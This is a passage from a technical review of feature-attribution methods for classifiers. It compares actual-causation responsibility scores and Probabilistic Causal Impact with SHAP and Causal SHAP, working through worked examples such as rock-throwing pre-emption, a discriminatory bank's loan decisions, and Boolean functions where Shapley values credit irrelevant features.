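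Criticality had a large effect when the number of changes was held constant. Among players one change away from being decisive, mean responsibility was 25 for a less critical player and 66 for a more critical one. Responsibility also varied among decisive players. In one pair of losses, a decisive player's mean blame was 84 when one change would have stopped the player from being decisive and 95 when it would have taken three. The formula gives every decisive player the maximum score of 1, so it cannot account for this difference.

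### Committee votes and expectations

In a later study of voting, *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum showed 208 participants the votes of committees with three or five members. They varied the members' parties, the party that supported the policy, the votes and the number of votes required, which produced 170 situations. Each participant judged 17 of these and rated the responsibility only of members whose votes matched the outcome.

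People held members more responsible the closer they came to being decisive, whatever the quota. They also held members more responsible for voting against most of the committee or against their own party. Among decisive members of a committee that passed a policy, for example, responsibility was highest when one vote was enough and the member was the only one in favour. Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute this to surprise, since a lone vote is less expected than one that many others also cast.

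The apparent effect of unusual votes might come partly from people dividing credit among fewer supporters. Against a reference in which everyone votes the other way, the Shapley value of a vote on the winning side is 1 divided by the number of votes on that side. A lone yes therefore scores 1, and one of five yes votes scores 1/5, although both voters may be decisive. Within a committee of a given size, the measure of surprise and the Shapley value rank these votes in the same order. But party membership changes how surprising a vote is without changing its Shapley value, and it did affect the ratings, so surprise is at least part of the explanation.

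In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked participants in one experiment to rate how surprising and how important a committee member's vote was. These ratings accurately predicted the responsibility judgments in a second experiment. Two more experiments extended the model to moral judgments. Importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of whether the member had acted wrongly.

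Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, found that an unexpected action earns more credit if it suggests good future performance and less if it suggests bad. Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015), in *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down*, found that people assign blame based on both how close an agent's action came to making a difference and how rational they presume the agent to be.

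These influences concern what an action reveals about a person's character, which inputs such as an applicant's income or a pixel's brightness do not have. The findings about substitutes, complements and distance from being decisive are more relevant to feature attribution, because they concern how inputs combine to produce an outcome. But the participants were judging chefs, players and politicians, and the experiments did not test whether people would judge a classifier's inputs in the same way.

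## Causes that were pre-empted: two rocks and an unread credit score

Pre-emption occurs when one factor stops another from taking effect. No vote or mistake did this in the elections and team games. The standard example involves two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. Most people would still say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

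### Suzy and Billy in two models

Chockler and Halpern model the case twice. Their smaller model has three variables: $ST=1$ if Suzy throws, $BT=1$ if Billy throws, and $BS=1$ if the bottle shatters, with $BS=\max(ST,BT)$. Since both throw, this is the OR function at the instance (1,1), and each throw is a cause with responsibility 1/2. The model would fit equally well if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment, so it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's as the cause.

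The larger model adds a variable for whose rock hits, $SH$ for Suzy's and $BH$ for Billy's:

$$SH=ST,\qquad BH=\min(BT,\,1-SH),\qquad BS=\max(SH,BH).$$

Suzy's rock hits whenever she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit. Both throw, so Suzy's rock hits ($SH=1$) and Billy's does not ($BH=0$). Suzy's throw is still a cause, under the contingency that Billy does not throw ($BT=0$).

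Billy's throw is no longer a cause. The natural contingency to test is $ST=0$, where the bottle shatters only if Billy throws, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and any of the remaining variables are set to their actual values. The actual value of $BH$ is 0, and if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit, the bottle stays whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other contingency works. Halpern's modified definition gives the same result. Freezing $BH$ at 0 makes the outcome depend on Suzy's throw, but freezing variables at their actual values never makes it depend on Billy's, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle.

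Suzy's degree of responsibility is less settled. In their introduction, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, because Suzy's throw becomes decisive after one change, Billy not throwing. But their formula gives Suzy 1 in the larger model, as they acknowledge when they work through the example. A contingency may hold $BT=1$ and $BH=0$, their actual values. With these fixed, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws. No variable has been changed from its actual value, so $k=0$.

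To get back to 1/2, they use an option in Halpern and Pearl's original theory that lets the modeller declare some settings not allowable. In the setting $ST=0$, $BT=1$, $BH=0$, Billy throws with nothing in his way and misses, although his aim is perfect in the story. If the modeller rules this setting out, the smallest remaining contingency is $BT=0$, which needs one change, so Suzy's responsibility is 1/2.

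This exclusion is awkward because it removes the same setting that AC2(b) used to show that Billy's throw was not a cause. The two don't formally contradict each other, because the restriction applies to contingencies and not to the values that AC2(b) restores. But Billy's miss then counts as unreasonable when it would raise Suzy's score and as acceptable when it removes his. Under the modified definition, the exclusion would change the verdict itself, because every contingency that makes Suzy's throw a cause holds $BH$ at 0. Without those contingencies, the smallest cause is the two throws together, so Billy's throw is part of the cause again.

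The later formula, $1/(|\vec X|+|\vec W|)$, gives Suzy 1/2 with no exclusion, because her throw is one variable and $BH$ is one frozen variable. The better number depends on what the score is for. For the elections, responsibility measured how easily the outcome could have been different. Billy's throw made the shattering harder to avoid, which supports 1/2. If the score is meant to identify who broke the bottle, 1 is the natural answer.

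The choice also affects blame. Suppose that before throwing, Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, Billy throws so hard that both rocks hit together, her rock hits first, or Billy doesn't throw. Her responsibility in these situations is 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. If the modeller excludes Billy's unexplained miss, the third value and her degree of blame both fall to 1/2.

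If the two throws are the players and the reference is that nobody throws, each throw gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models. The larger model changes how the throws produce the outcome, but $BS$ is still 1 exactly when at least one child throws. Adding the hits as players doesn't help much if the worth of a coalition is computed from the last equation, $BS=\max(SH,BH)$. Suzy's hit then gets 1 and Billy's hit, which doesn't occur, gets 0, but both throws also get 0 because they don't appear in that equation.

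### The bank that reads only men's credit scores

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give a loan example with the same structure. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is a man, and it rejects everyone else outright. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and the bank refuses her. Their equations are

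$$\begin{aligned}\textit{check}&=\textit{male},\\ \textit{failed}&=\textit{check}\wedge\neg\textit{good credit},\\ \textit{loan}&=\textit{male}\wedge\neg\textit{failed}.\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $\textit{loan}=\textit{male}\wedge\textit{good credit}$. An auditor who can only submit applications and record the decisions would learn nothing about the bank beyond this AND function.

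On that function, both methods score gender and credit equally. Changing only Alice's gender or only her credit leaves her without a loan, while changing both gets her one, so each feature has responsibility 1/2. For SHAP with a uniform background, the average output is 1/4, and fixing either feature at Alice's value lowers it to 0. Whichever feature is fixed first gets −1/4 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of −1/8.

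The tie disappears if the model has a separate variable, $\textit{failed}$, for whether Alice failed a credit check. Its value is 0 because the bank never checked her credit. If $\textit{failed}$ stays frozen at 0 and her gender changes to male, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Her credit is not a cause, because as long as she is a woman, the bank refuses her regardless of her score and of which other variables are frozen. Gender has responsibility 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula and 1/2 under the later one, and credit has 0 under both.

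So the improvement comes from modelling the mechanism. The responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues lacks this improvement because their causal model of a classifier contains only the inputs and the output. Suppose a second bank reads the credit score first and looks at gender only if the score is good. It approves exactly the same applicants as the Old Boys' Club Bank, but here Alice's credit is the only cause of her refusal. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two banks.

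Even a model of the mechanism may not break the tie, because the verdict depends on which variables describe it. Suppose the record shows passed checks instead of failed ones:

$$\textit{passed}=\textit{check}\wedge\textit{good credit},\qquad \textit{loan}=\textit{passed}.$$

The policy and the decisions are unchanged, and $\textit{passed}=0$ for Alice. If only her gender changes, the bank checks her credit and she does not pass. Freezing $\textit{passed}$ at 0 also rules out a loan. She gets a loan only if both her gender and her credit score change, so each again has responsibility 1/2 under all three versions of the definition.

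A man with neither a failed nor a passed check on his record gets the loan in the first model but not in the second. The claim that Alice lost the loan because of her gender alone therefore depends on what the bank would do in a situation that its policy never produces. Urbaniak and colleagues support their verdict by tracing how the refusal came about. In their equations, credit acts only through $\textit{failed}$, which is false for Alice, so credit contributes nothing. But this argument uses the same equations, and a sceptic could reply that they were chosen to give that answer.

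### What SHAP and Causal SHAP give for Alice

For their comparison with SHAP, Urbaniak and colleagues add chance to the bank's policy. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and it refuses anyone it hasn't checked. A man who fails the check still gets the loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10% of the time. Gender and credit are independent, and each value has probability 1/2. The chance of a loan is then 0 for a woman with bad credit, 0.18 for a woman with good credit, 0.045 for a man with bad credit and 0.90 for a man with good credit. The average across the four groups is 0.281.

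The Shapley values for the probability of refusal are 0.107 for Alice's gender and 0.174 for her credit, so SHAP ranks credit first. For Bob, a man with bad credit whom the bank also refuses, the values are −0.107 for gender and 0.343 for credit.

Causal SHAP, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the value function. Instead of conditioning on the features in the coalition, it sets them by intervention:

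$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

Features outside the coalition then change only if a feature in it affects them. Here neither gender nor credit influences the other, so Causal SHAP gives the same values as SHAP.

SHAP ranks credit first because credit matters more to this bank on average. Across all applicants, good credit raises the chance of a loan by 0.518, and being male raises it by 0.383. SHAP measures how Alice's features move the prediction away from the average, and the bank's failure to check her score doesn't affect that. Urbaniak and colleagues instead blame the ranking on a correlation between bad credit and failed checks, which is doubtful because the function's only two inputs are independent.

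They also criticise SHAP for giving gender the same magnitude, 0.107, for Alice and Bob, although gender mattered more to Alice's refusal. The comparison ignores the signs, which correctly show that being a woman raised Alice's risk of refusal and being a man lowered Bob's. Their own standard requires Bob's gender to have some responsibility for his refusal, since it led the bank to check his credit. It is reasonable to ask about that responsibility, but a Shapley value doesn't measure it.

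Adding the check result as a third feature doesn't fix Causal SHAP. For Alice, the magnitudes are 0.097 for gender, 0.176 for credit and 0.007 for the check result, so credit still ranks first. For Bob, the values are undefined. Causal SHAP sets his check result to failed regardless of his credit, then averages over good and bad credit. But nobody with good credit can fail the check, and Urbaniak and colleagues' function has no value for that combination. Plain SHAP has the same problem for both applicants if it draws the missing features independently. A trained classifier would return some number for the impossible applicant, so in practice the score would be unreliable rather than undefined.

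Their other example is a chain in which $X$ influences $M$ and $M$ influences $Y$, with random noise at each step. When all three variables equal 1 and their means are 0.5, plain SHAP and causal SHAP both give $X$ and $M$ 0.25 each for the prediction of $Y$. When the task is to predict $X$ from $M$ and $Y$, plain SHAP gives $Y$ a score of 0.139, although $Y$ has no influence on $X$. Causal SHAP lowers that score to 0 but raises the score of $M$ from 0.219 to 0.357, although $M$ has no influence on $X$ either.

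These scores would be wrong as claims about what produced $X$. But 0.357 for $M$ is right as an explanation of the predictor, because the best predictor of $X$ uses only $M$ and its output exceeds the average by that amount. The example is a good warning against reading SHAP scores as causes in the world, but it doesn't show that they misdescribe the model.

### Averaging over contingencies

Urbaniak and colleagues propose their own score, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI). It measures how often a randomly drawn contingency makes the outcome depend on the candidate cause, rather than whether any contingency does.

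The user first chooses the suspects, which are the variables that might be causes, and the variables that a contingency may freeze. The user also supplies a distribution $\Gamma$ over pairs $(C,W)$, where $C$ is a set of suspects to change and $W$ is a set of variables to freeze, and a distribution over alternative values for the suspects. The score of feature $i$ then comes from repeating these steps:

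1. Draw the random factors in the causal model, and draw a pair $(C,W)$ in which $C$ contains $i$.
2. Run the model with $C$ and $W$ at their actual values, and call the outcome $Y^s$.
3. Run it again with the same random factors and the same $W$, but with alternative values for $C$, and call the outcome $Y^n$.
4. Count a success if $Y^s$ equals the actual outcome $y^*$ and $Y^n$ does not.

The first run tests whether the actual values are sufficient for the outcome, and the second tests whether they are necessary. The share of successes, multiplied by the probability that a set drawn from $\Gamma$ contains $i$, estimates

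$$\mathrm{PCI}_i=\sum_{(C,W):\,i\in C}\Gamma(C,W)\,\Pr(Y^s=y^*\text{ and }Y^n\neq y^*\mid C,W).$$

For numerical outcomes, the user can replace the count in step 4 with a measure of distance, such as $|Y^n-y^*|-|Y^s-y^*|$.

For Alice, the suspects are gender and credit, and a contingency may freeze only the failed check. The three non-empty sets of suspects are equally likely, and so are freezing and not freezing, so each of the six combinations has weight 1/6. The bank always refuses her when she has her actual values, so only the second run matters.

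| Changed | Failed check frozen? | Chance that Alice gets the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | 0.045 |
| Gender | Yes | 0.71 |
| Credit | No | 0.18 |
| Credit | Yes | 0 |
| Both | No | 0.90 |
| Both | Yes | 0.71 |

The second row shows the effect of freezing. With probability 0.7, the bank would check Alice as a man but not as a woman. In that case $\textit{failed}$ stays frozen at 0, and she would get the loan as a man. With probability 0.2, the bank would check her either way. Her failure then stays frozen, and she would get the loan as a man only 5% of the time. The total is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71.

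Adding the four rows that change gender and dividing by six gives gender a score of 0.394. Credit scores 0.298 by the same calculation. Without freezing, credit would rank first, with 0.36 to gender's 0.315, so freezing the variable reverses the ranking. Urbaniak and colleagues print scores of 0.263 and 0.199 for Alice, two-thirds of the frozen values calculated here. Their scores match a variant in which the two runs draw their sets separately, whereas the default they define uses one draw for both, but the ranking is the same under either version.

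They argue that averaging is also better in principle. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In a second case, the person drops it two hundred feet away, where it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and sets it on fire. A test that needs only one suitable contingency makes the dropped match equally a cause in both cases. With an average, the user can give little weight to freak circumstances, so that the person gets a lower score in the second case. This is an advantage over $1/(k+1)$, which counts changes regardless of how likely they are. But the scores then depend on the weights the user chooses.

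### Credit for joining a set

The bank example shows a weakness in PCI. Of the 0.298 that credit receives, 0.268 comes from the two rows that also change gender. PCI attributes the full effect of those changes to credit, even when changing gender under the same contingency would have been enough.

Urbaniak and colleagues want a pre-empted cause to keep a small share of responsibility, reflecting the chance that the pre-emption would fail. The original bank never checks women's credit scores, so that chance is zero. Yet the same weights give gender 1/2 and credit 1/3, even though credit is not an actual cause.

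The problem extends to features that the bank ignores. If Alice's shoe size is added as a third suspect, and all seven non-empty sets of suspects are equally likely, PCI gives shoe size a score of 3/14, or about 0.21, because some of the sets that contain it also contain gender. Responsibility gives it 0. The Shapley value is also 0 because, unlike PCI, it subtracts the effect of the other members of a coalition without shoe size.

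One remedy is to change only one suspect at a time, which Urbaniak and colleagues allow as a setting. Shoe size then scores 0, and in the version with chance, gender scores 0.189 and credit 0.045, a much clearer separation. But this setting fails for overdetermined outcomes such as $x_1\vee x_2$ at (1,1), where both features would score 0. They sensibly recommend checking whether the ranking changes as the sets of suspects get larger, but this check doesn't show which ranking to trust if it changes.

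### What a positive score proves

Urbaniak and colleagues say in their introduction that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. Their theorems are narrower, because they apply to sets of suspects with the random factors held at one particular value, and they use the modified definition.

The total score of a set $C$ over all contingencies is positive if and only if the outcome happened (AC1) and changing $C$ under some contingency would undo it (AC2). The main requirements for this result are that every pair of disjoint sets $(C,W)$ has some chance of being drawn, every alternative setting of the suspects has positive probability, and no suspect is a deterministic function of the others. Continuous variables need further technical conditions.

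The missing condition is minimality, AC3. The set containing gender and shoe size has a positive score because changing both can get Alice the loan. To recover the actual causes, we have to discard every set that has a smaller subset with a positive score. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that the positive-scoring sets that remain are exactly the actual causes among the suspects. A single feature can have a positive score without being a cause, as shoe size does.

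Choosing the set with the highest score cannot replace the filter in general. That set is an actual cause if $\Gamma$ favours smaller sets and enlarging a set never makes the outcome easier to undo. The OR function violates the second condition, since undoing the outcome requires changing both inputs.

### Agreement checks, larger problems and house prices

The main test of agreement with actual causation uses an artificial model that contains an ordinary cause, overdetermined causes, a pre-empted cause and an irrelevant variable. Urbaniak and colleagues derived the correct verdicts analytically and made ten comparisons across two cases. PCI passed all ten. For example, it scored the active cause above the pre-empted one, and its score for the irrelevant variable was indistinguishable from noise. A difference between scores counted only if it exceeded about 0.15, a threshold that represents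 sampling error. So PCI can separate the standard patterns, but the evidence is limited because the same team designed the model and the checks, and made only ten comparisons on one model.

The scaling runs use enlarged versions of the throwing problem. Exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables. A version of PCI that uses only the second run, with the changed values, reached between 73 and 145 variables before hitting a 60-minute limit. Its rate of correct attributions stayed at or above 0.85 up to 89 variables according to the paper's introduction, but only up to about 60 according to the paper's overview of the experiments.

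The throwing problem is well suited to sampling, however. If freezing a set of variables reveals a cause, freezing any larger set that contains it does too, so a search restricted to small sets misses little. Other models may lack this property. If an outcome depends on a feature only when ten particular variables are frozen, and each variable has an even chance of being frozen, each draw has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing the dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that in the worst case sampling can take as much computation as enumeration.

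PCI has also been applied to an epidemic model with two policies, lockdown and masks, whose outcome is whether peak infections exceed a threshold. The but-for test can't separate the policies, while PCI gives lockdown about twice the score of masks. Lockdown came first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. This example extends PCI to continuous processes that change over time, which exact methods for actual causation don't handle.

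The largest application is to a house-price model in commercial use, with components trained on millions of data points. SHAP puts almost all of the attribution on a few variables close to the final valuation, whereas PCI spreads it across variables further upstream. The variables are unnamed because of a confidentiality agreement, so readers can't judge which attribution is more plausible, and nobody knows the correct one. Urbaniak and colleagues claim only that the method is feasible at this scale, and the example doesn't support a stronger claim.

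PCI also needs more information than SHAP or Causal SHAP. Causal SHAP adds only a causal graph to SHAP's requirements, while PCI needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened to the same individual under different conditions. Data alone often can't determine which such model is right. Urbaniak and colleagues suggest averaging over several plausible models, which accounts for some of this uncertainty but still depends on which models the user considers plausible.

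### Neural networks whose inputs influence each other

The bank example concerned a mechanism between the inputs and the decision. A related problem arises when the inputs influence each other. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) combine a neural network with a causal model of its inputs, which are all Boolean, and compute actual causes exactly under the modified definition.

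In the running example, a network predicts whether a loan applicant will default. High income can lead to high expenses. High expenses without a high income can lead to negative cash flow, and negative cash flow without a guarantor can lead to unsecured exposure. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network predicts a risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk.

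For each candidate cause, the method reverses the values of its variables. Every other variable either keeps its actual value or follows its equation. Each variable can therefore play one of three roles, so 28 variables give $3^{28}$, or about $2.3\times10^{13}$, combinations. To avoid trying them one by one, Strobel and colleagues leave some roles undecided and calculate the range of outputs the network could give, however those roles are assigned.

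If every output in the range is still high risk, the method discards the whole group of combinations. If every output is low risk, it has found a contingency that works. Otherwise it fixes the role of one more variable and calculates the range again. It tries smaller candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, so every cause it reports is minimal. The method returns a complete list of actual causes, each with its smallest contingency. This list is enough to calculate responsibility as $1/(|\vec X|+|\vec W|)$, although the method does not report degrees of responsibility.

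On artificial problems, the method found all the causes in models with up to 28 variables within 180 seconds per case. With 30 variables, it finished two-thirds of the cases. In 68.7% of the cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single explanation would often miss others. The method doesn't scale as well as PCI, but its answers are exact and it doesn't miss rare contingencies.

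Strobel and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring the links between inputs, in a case study of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Treating the inputs as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes. According to their causal model, 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious, though that figure depends on the model being accurate. The responsibility index for black-box classifiers assumes independent inputs, and these results suggest that the assumption can matter in practice.

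The loan example shows how much can depend on that model's details. Its equations represent unexplained influences by reversing a variable's predicted value. They predict no negative cash flow for someone with high income and high expenses, but this applicant has it, so the reversal must be active, and it stays active in every hypothetical case. If the applicant's income is changed to low while expenses are held at high, the equations predict negative cash flow, the reversal applies again, and the cash-flow problem disappears. A drop in income with unchanged spending should not solve a cash-flow problem. The algorithm would still correctly compute the actual causes for these equations, but a loan officer would have good reason to reject the equations.

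## Boolean classifiers in which Shapley values credit an irrelevant feature

The two kinds of score disagreed in the bank and rock-throwing examples because of a mechanism that inputs and outputs don't reveal, but they can also disagree about a plain Boolean function whose inputs don't influence each other. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched all functions of four binary features for instances where SHAP gives a non-zero score to a feature that no minimal explanation of the output contains. They found at least one such instance for almost every function. They calculated the Shapley values exactly, with a uniform background, so sampling error can't explain the result.

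### Relevant features and minimal sets

A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the output regardless of the other features' values, and minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set for the instance, and irrelevant otherwise. Each such set can be read as a rule. For $x_1$ AND $x_2$ at (0,1), the only minimal sufficient set is {1}, which gives the rule that the output is 0 if $x_1=0$. Removing an irrelevant feature from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore appeal to Occam's razor and see no reason to mention irrelevant features in an explanation.

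Relevance is related to the minimal change sets that determine responsibility. A set of features is sufficient when no change to the remaining features can alter the output, or equivalently, when it shares at least one feature with every minimal change set. The minimal sufficient sets are the sets that overlap with every minimal change set but would not if any one feature were removed. The same holds with the two kinds of set exchanged.

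It follows that the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal change sets contain the same features overall. Suppose feature $i$ belongs to a minimal change set $C$, and take $i$ together with every feature outside $C$. This selection overlaps with $C$ only at $i$, and it overlaps with every other minimal change set because none of them lies entirely inside $C$. The selection is therefore sufficient, so it contains a minimal sufficient set. That set must also overlap with $C$, which it can do only at $i$, so $i$ is relevant. The same argument with the two kinds of set exchanged proves the converse.

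When features are binary, a feature has non-zero responsibility under the updated definition exactly when some minimal change set contains it, so the features with non-zero responsibility are the relevant ones. When features have more than two values, only the modified definition guarantees this, as in the example of the lamp with three switches.

### $x_1$ AND $x_2$ at (0,1)

The output at (0,1) is 0, and changing $x_1$ alone makes it 1, so $x_1$ has responsibility 1. The feature $x_2$ has responsibility 0 under every version of the definition, because changing it from 1 to 0 can never produce an output of 1.

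With a uniform background, the expected output is 1/4 when no feature is fixed. It is 1/2 when only $x_2$ is fixed at 1, and 0 whenever $x_1$ is fixed at 0, whether or not $x_2$ is also fixed. Fixing $x_1$ lowers the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and by 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −3/8. Fixing $x_2$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +1/8. The two values sum to −1/4, which is the actual output, 0, minus the expected output, 1/4.

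SHAP ranks the features correctly here, but the irrelevant feature's score is a third the magnitude of the relevant feature's. With more features, the ranking can be wrong too.

### A relevant feature that scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, work through a function of four features:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1\wedge x_2&\text{if }x_3=0,\\x_1&\text{if }x_3=1\text{ and }x_4=0,\\x_2&\text{if }x_3=1\text{ and }x_4=1.\end{cases}$$

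The last two features determine which of the three rules applies. At the instance (0,0,1,1), the function returns $x_2$, which is 0.

The two minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,4}. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 0 guarantees an output of 0 under all three rules. Fixing $x_2=0$ and $x_4=1$ also guarantees 0, because the function then either copies $x_2$ or requires $x_2$ to be 1. The minimal change sets are {2} and {1,4}. Changing the pair works because setting $x_1=1$ and $x_4=0$ makes the function copy an input equal to 1. None of these sets contains $x_3$.

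| Feature | Smallest change set containing it | Responsibility | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | {1,4} | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| $x_2$ | {2} | 1 | −1/3 |
| $x_3$ | none | 0 | 1/12 |
| $x_4$ | {1,4} | 1/2 | 0 |

SHAP gives $x_4$ a score of 0 because its contributions cancel. If a coalition contains $x_1$ but not $x_2$, adding $x_4=1$ raises the expected output, because the function becomes more likely to copy $x_2$, which might be 1. If the coalition contains $x_2$ but not $x_1$, adding $x_4$ lowers the expected output by the same amount. These contributions are as large as 1/4, so the zero does not mean that $x_4$ had no effect on the calculation.

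The irrelevant feature $x_3$ scores 1/12 because setting it to 1 rules out the AND, the hardest of the three rules to satisfy. That raises the expected output from 3/8 to 1/2. But once $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both known to be 0, the choice of rule doesn't affect the output.

### How often the failures occur

There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, each with 16 instances. Huang and Marques-Silva checked all of them for four kinds of failure. A function appears in the table if at least one of its instances shows the failure.

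| Failure | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| In the same instance, a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

These shares overstate how common the more serious failures are. Features are wrongly ordered in 105,184 of 1,048,576 instances, about one in ten. The last failure occurs in 5,728 instances, about one in 180.

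In their second paper, Huang and Marques-Silva added a fifth failure, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Their example classifier outputs 1 if $x_4=1$ and exactly two of the other three features are 1. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0, and changing any one of the first three features turns it into 1, so each of these has responsibility 1. SHAP gives about −0.12 to each of the first three features and 0.17 to the fourth, which is irrelevant.

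The first paper also covers decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets with six to ten binary features. No relevant feature had a Shapley value of 0 in these trees. But an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least 3.1% of instances in every dataset, and in 59.4% of instances in the worst dataset. In one dataset with nine features, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant in 25.8% of instances. These results are better evidence of a practical problem than the enumeration, since most of the 65,536 functions are unlike anything people would train. However, the datasets are still small and purely Boolean.

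Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the failures persist as the number of features grows. To make a relevant feature score 0, they take two copies of any non-constant function, each with its own features, and add a switch feature that selects one copy. At an instance where both copies have the same inputs and output 1, the switch is relevant, but its contributions cancel. The proofs show that such functions exist at larger sizes but give little information about how common they are. For the last failure in the table, the proof guarantees at least two functions with four features, while the search found 2,592. For ten features, it guarantees at least 65,534 out of $2^{1024}$ functions.

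### What the score of +1/8 measures

Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that their method gives a contribution of 0 to any feature with no influence on the prediction. The axiom behind this promise covers only features that add nothing to any coalition, so the functions above can seem to break the promise without violating the axiom. In $x_1$ AND $x_2$ at (0,1), $x_2$ adds 1/4 to the empty coalition, so the axiom doesn't apply to it. SHAP's score correctly reflects that learning $x_2=1$ raises the expected output. The two sides disagree about whether that counts as influence on an output that $x_1$ alone determines.

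The credit that SHAP gives to irrelevant features can show a refused loan applicant which of her attributes counted in her favour. Suppose that an output of 1 means that the bank grants the loan, and that raising a feature from 0 to 1 can only help. When the bank refuses an applicant, every feature on which she has a 1 is irrelevant, because lowering it could never help her get the loan. Responsibility gives these features 0, the same score it gives to features that the bank never looks at, so it can't show her which ones counted in her favour.

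Under this defence, one reads only the scores whose sign matches the outcome, but irrelevant features can still have such scores. Huang and Marques-Silva give a function that simplifies to $x_1\wedge(x_2\vee x_3)$. At (0,0,1) the output is 0 and only $x_1$ is relevant, yet $x_2$ scores −1/24, with the same sign as $x_1$. It gets this score because its value matters for some other inputs, but here $x_1=0$ is enough to make the output 0. The defence also doesn't help when a relevant feature scores 0 because its contributions cancel.

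The background explains part of the problem. When features are independent, a SHAP score with a uniform background is the average of the scores against every possible reference input. For AND at (0,1), $x_2$ scores 0 against three of the four references. All its credit comes from the fourth, (1,0), where $x_1$ scores −1/2 and $x_2$ scores +1/2, although (1,0) and (0,1) both output 0. Against (1,1), the only input with a different output, the scores are −1 and 0, which match the responsibilities apart from the sign. That makes (1,1) the better reference for explaining why the output was 0 and not 1, but choosing a reference with a different output doesn't always work.

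Huang and Marques-Silva also claim that these scores mislead human decision makers, but neither paper tests this on people. The experiment with four chefs gives some reason to doubt the claim, because participants still blamed chef A when chef B's success had made A irrelevant in this sense. People who blame an irrelevant player may not object to a small score for an irrelevant feature. Ranking an irrelevant feature first is harder to defend, especially if the reader wants to know which feature to change.

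### Changing what a coalition is worth

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (*Towards trustable SHAP scores*, 2024) keep Shapley's averaging and attribute the problem to the value function. They start with a regression model whose output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2=0$ and 3/2 when $x_2=1$. At (1,1), the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1/4. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because fixing $x_1$ before $x_2$ raises the expected output by 1/4, fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output by 1/4, and SHAP averages the two changes.

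A Boolean output can't produce a result this bad. If one feature guarantees a Boolean output by itself, fixing that feature always moves the expected output towards the actual one or leaves it unchanged, so the feature's contributions can't cancel. In the regression model, the expected output can be above or below the actual one, depending on which other features are already fixed.

The problem also occurs with a single reference input. Létoffé and colleagues give a classifier with classes 0, 1 and 2, which outputs 1 if $x_1=1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. At (1,1) with the reference (0,0), $x_1$ again scores 0 even though $x_1=1$ guarantees the output, and $x_2$ scores 1. The scores also depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, which is hard to justify for classes such as "cat" and "dog".

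Létoffé and colleagues' milder repair replaces the model's output with a yes-or-no test of whether the output is the same as for the instance. The worth of a coalition is then the probability of getting the same output when the coalition's features are fixed. In the regression example, if any difference counts as a change, $x_1$ scores 1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0. They tried the repair on six small decision trees with non-Boolean outputs and 112 instances in total. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 instances, and the modified tool never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the 43 failures are weak evidence about ordinary models.

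For a Boolean classifier, however, the milder repair changes nothing except possibly the signs. In the AND example, $x_2$ still gets a score of magnitude 1/8. The stronger repair gives a coalition credit only if it guarantees the output:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the features in }S\text{ are sufficient for the output,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

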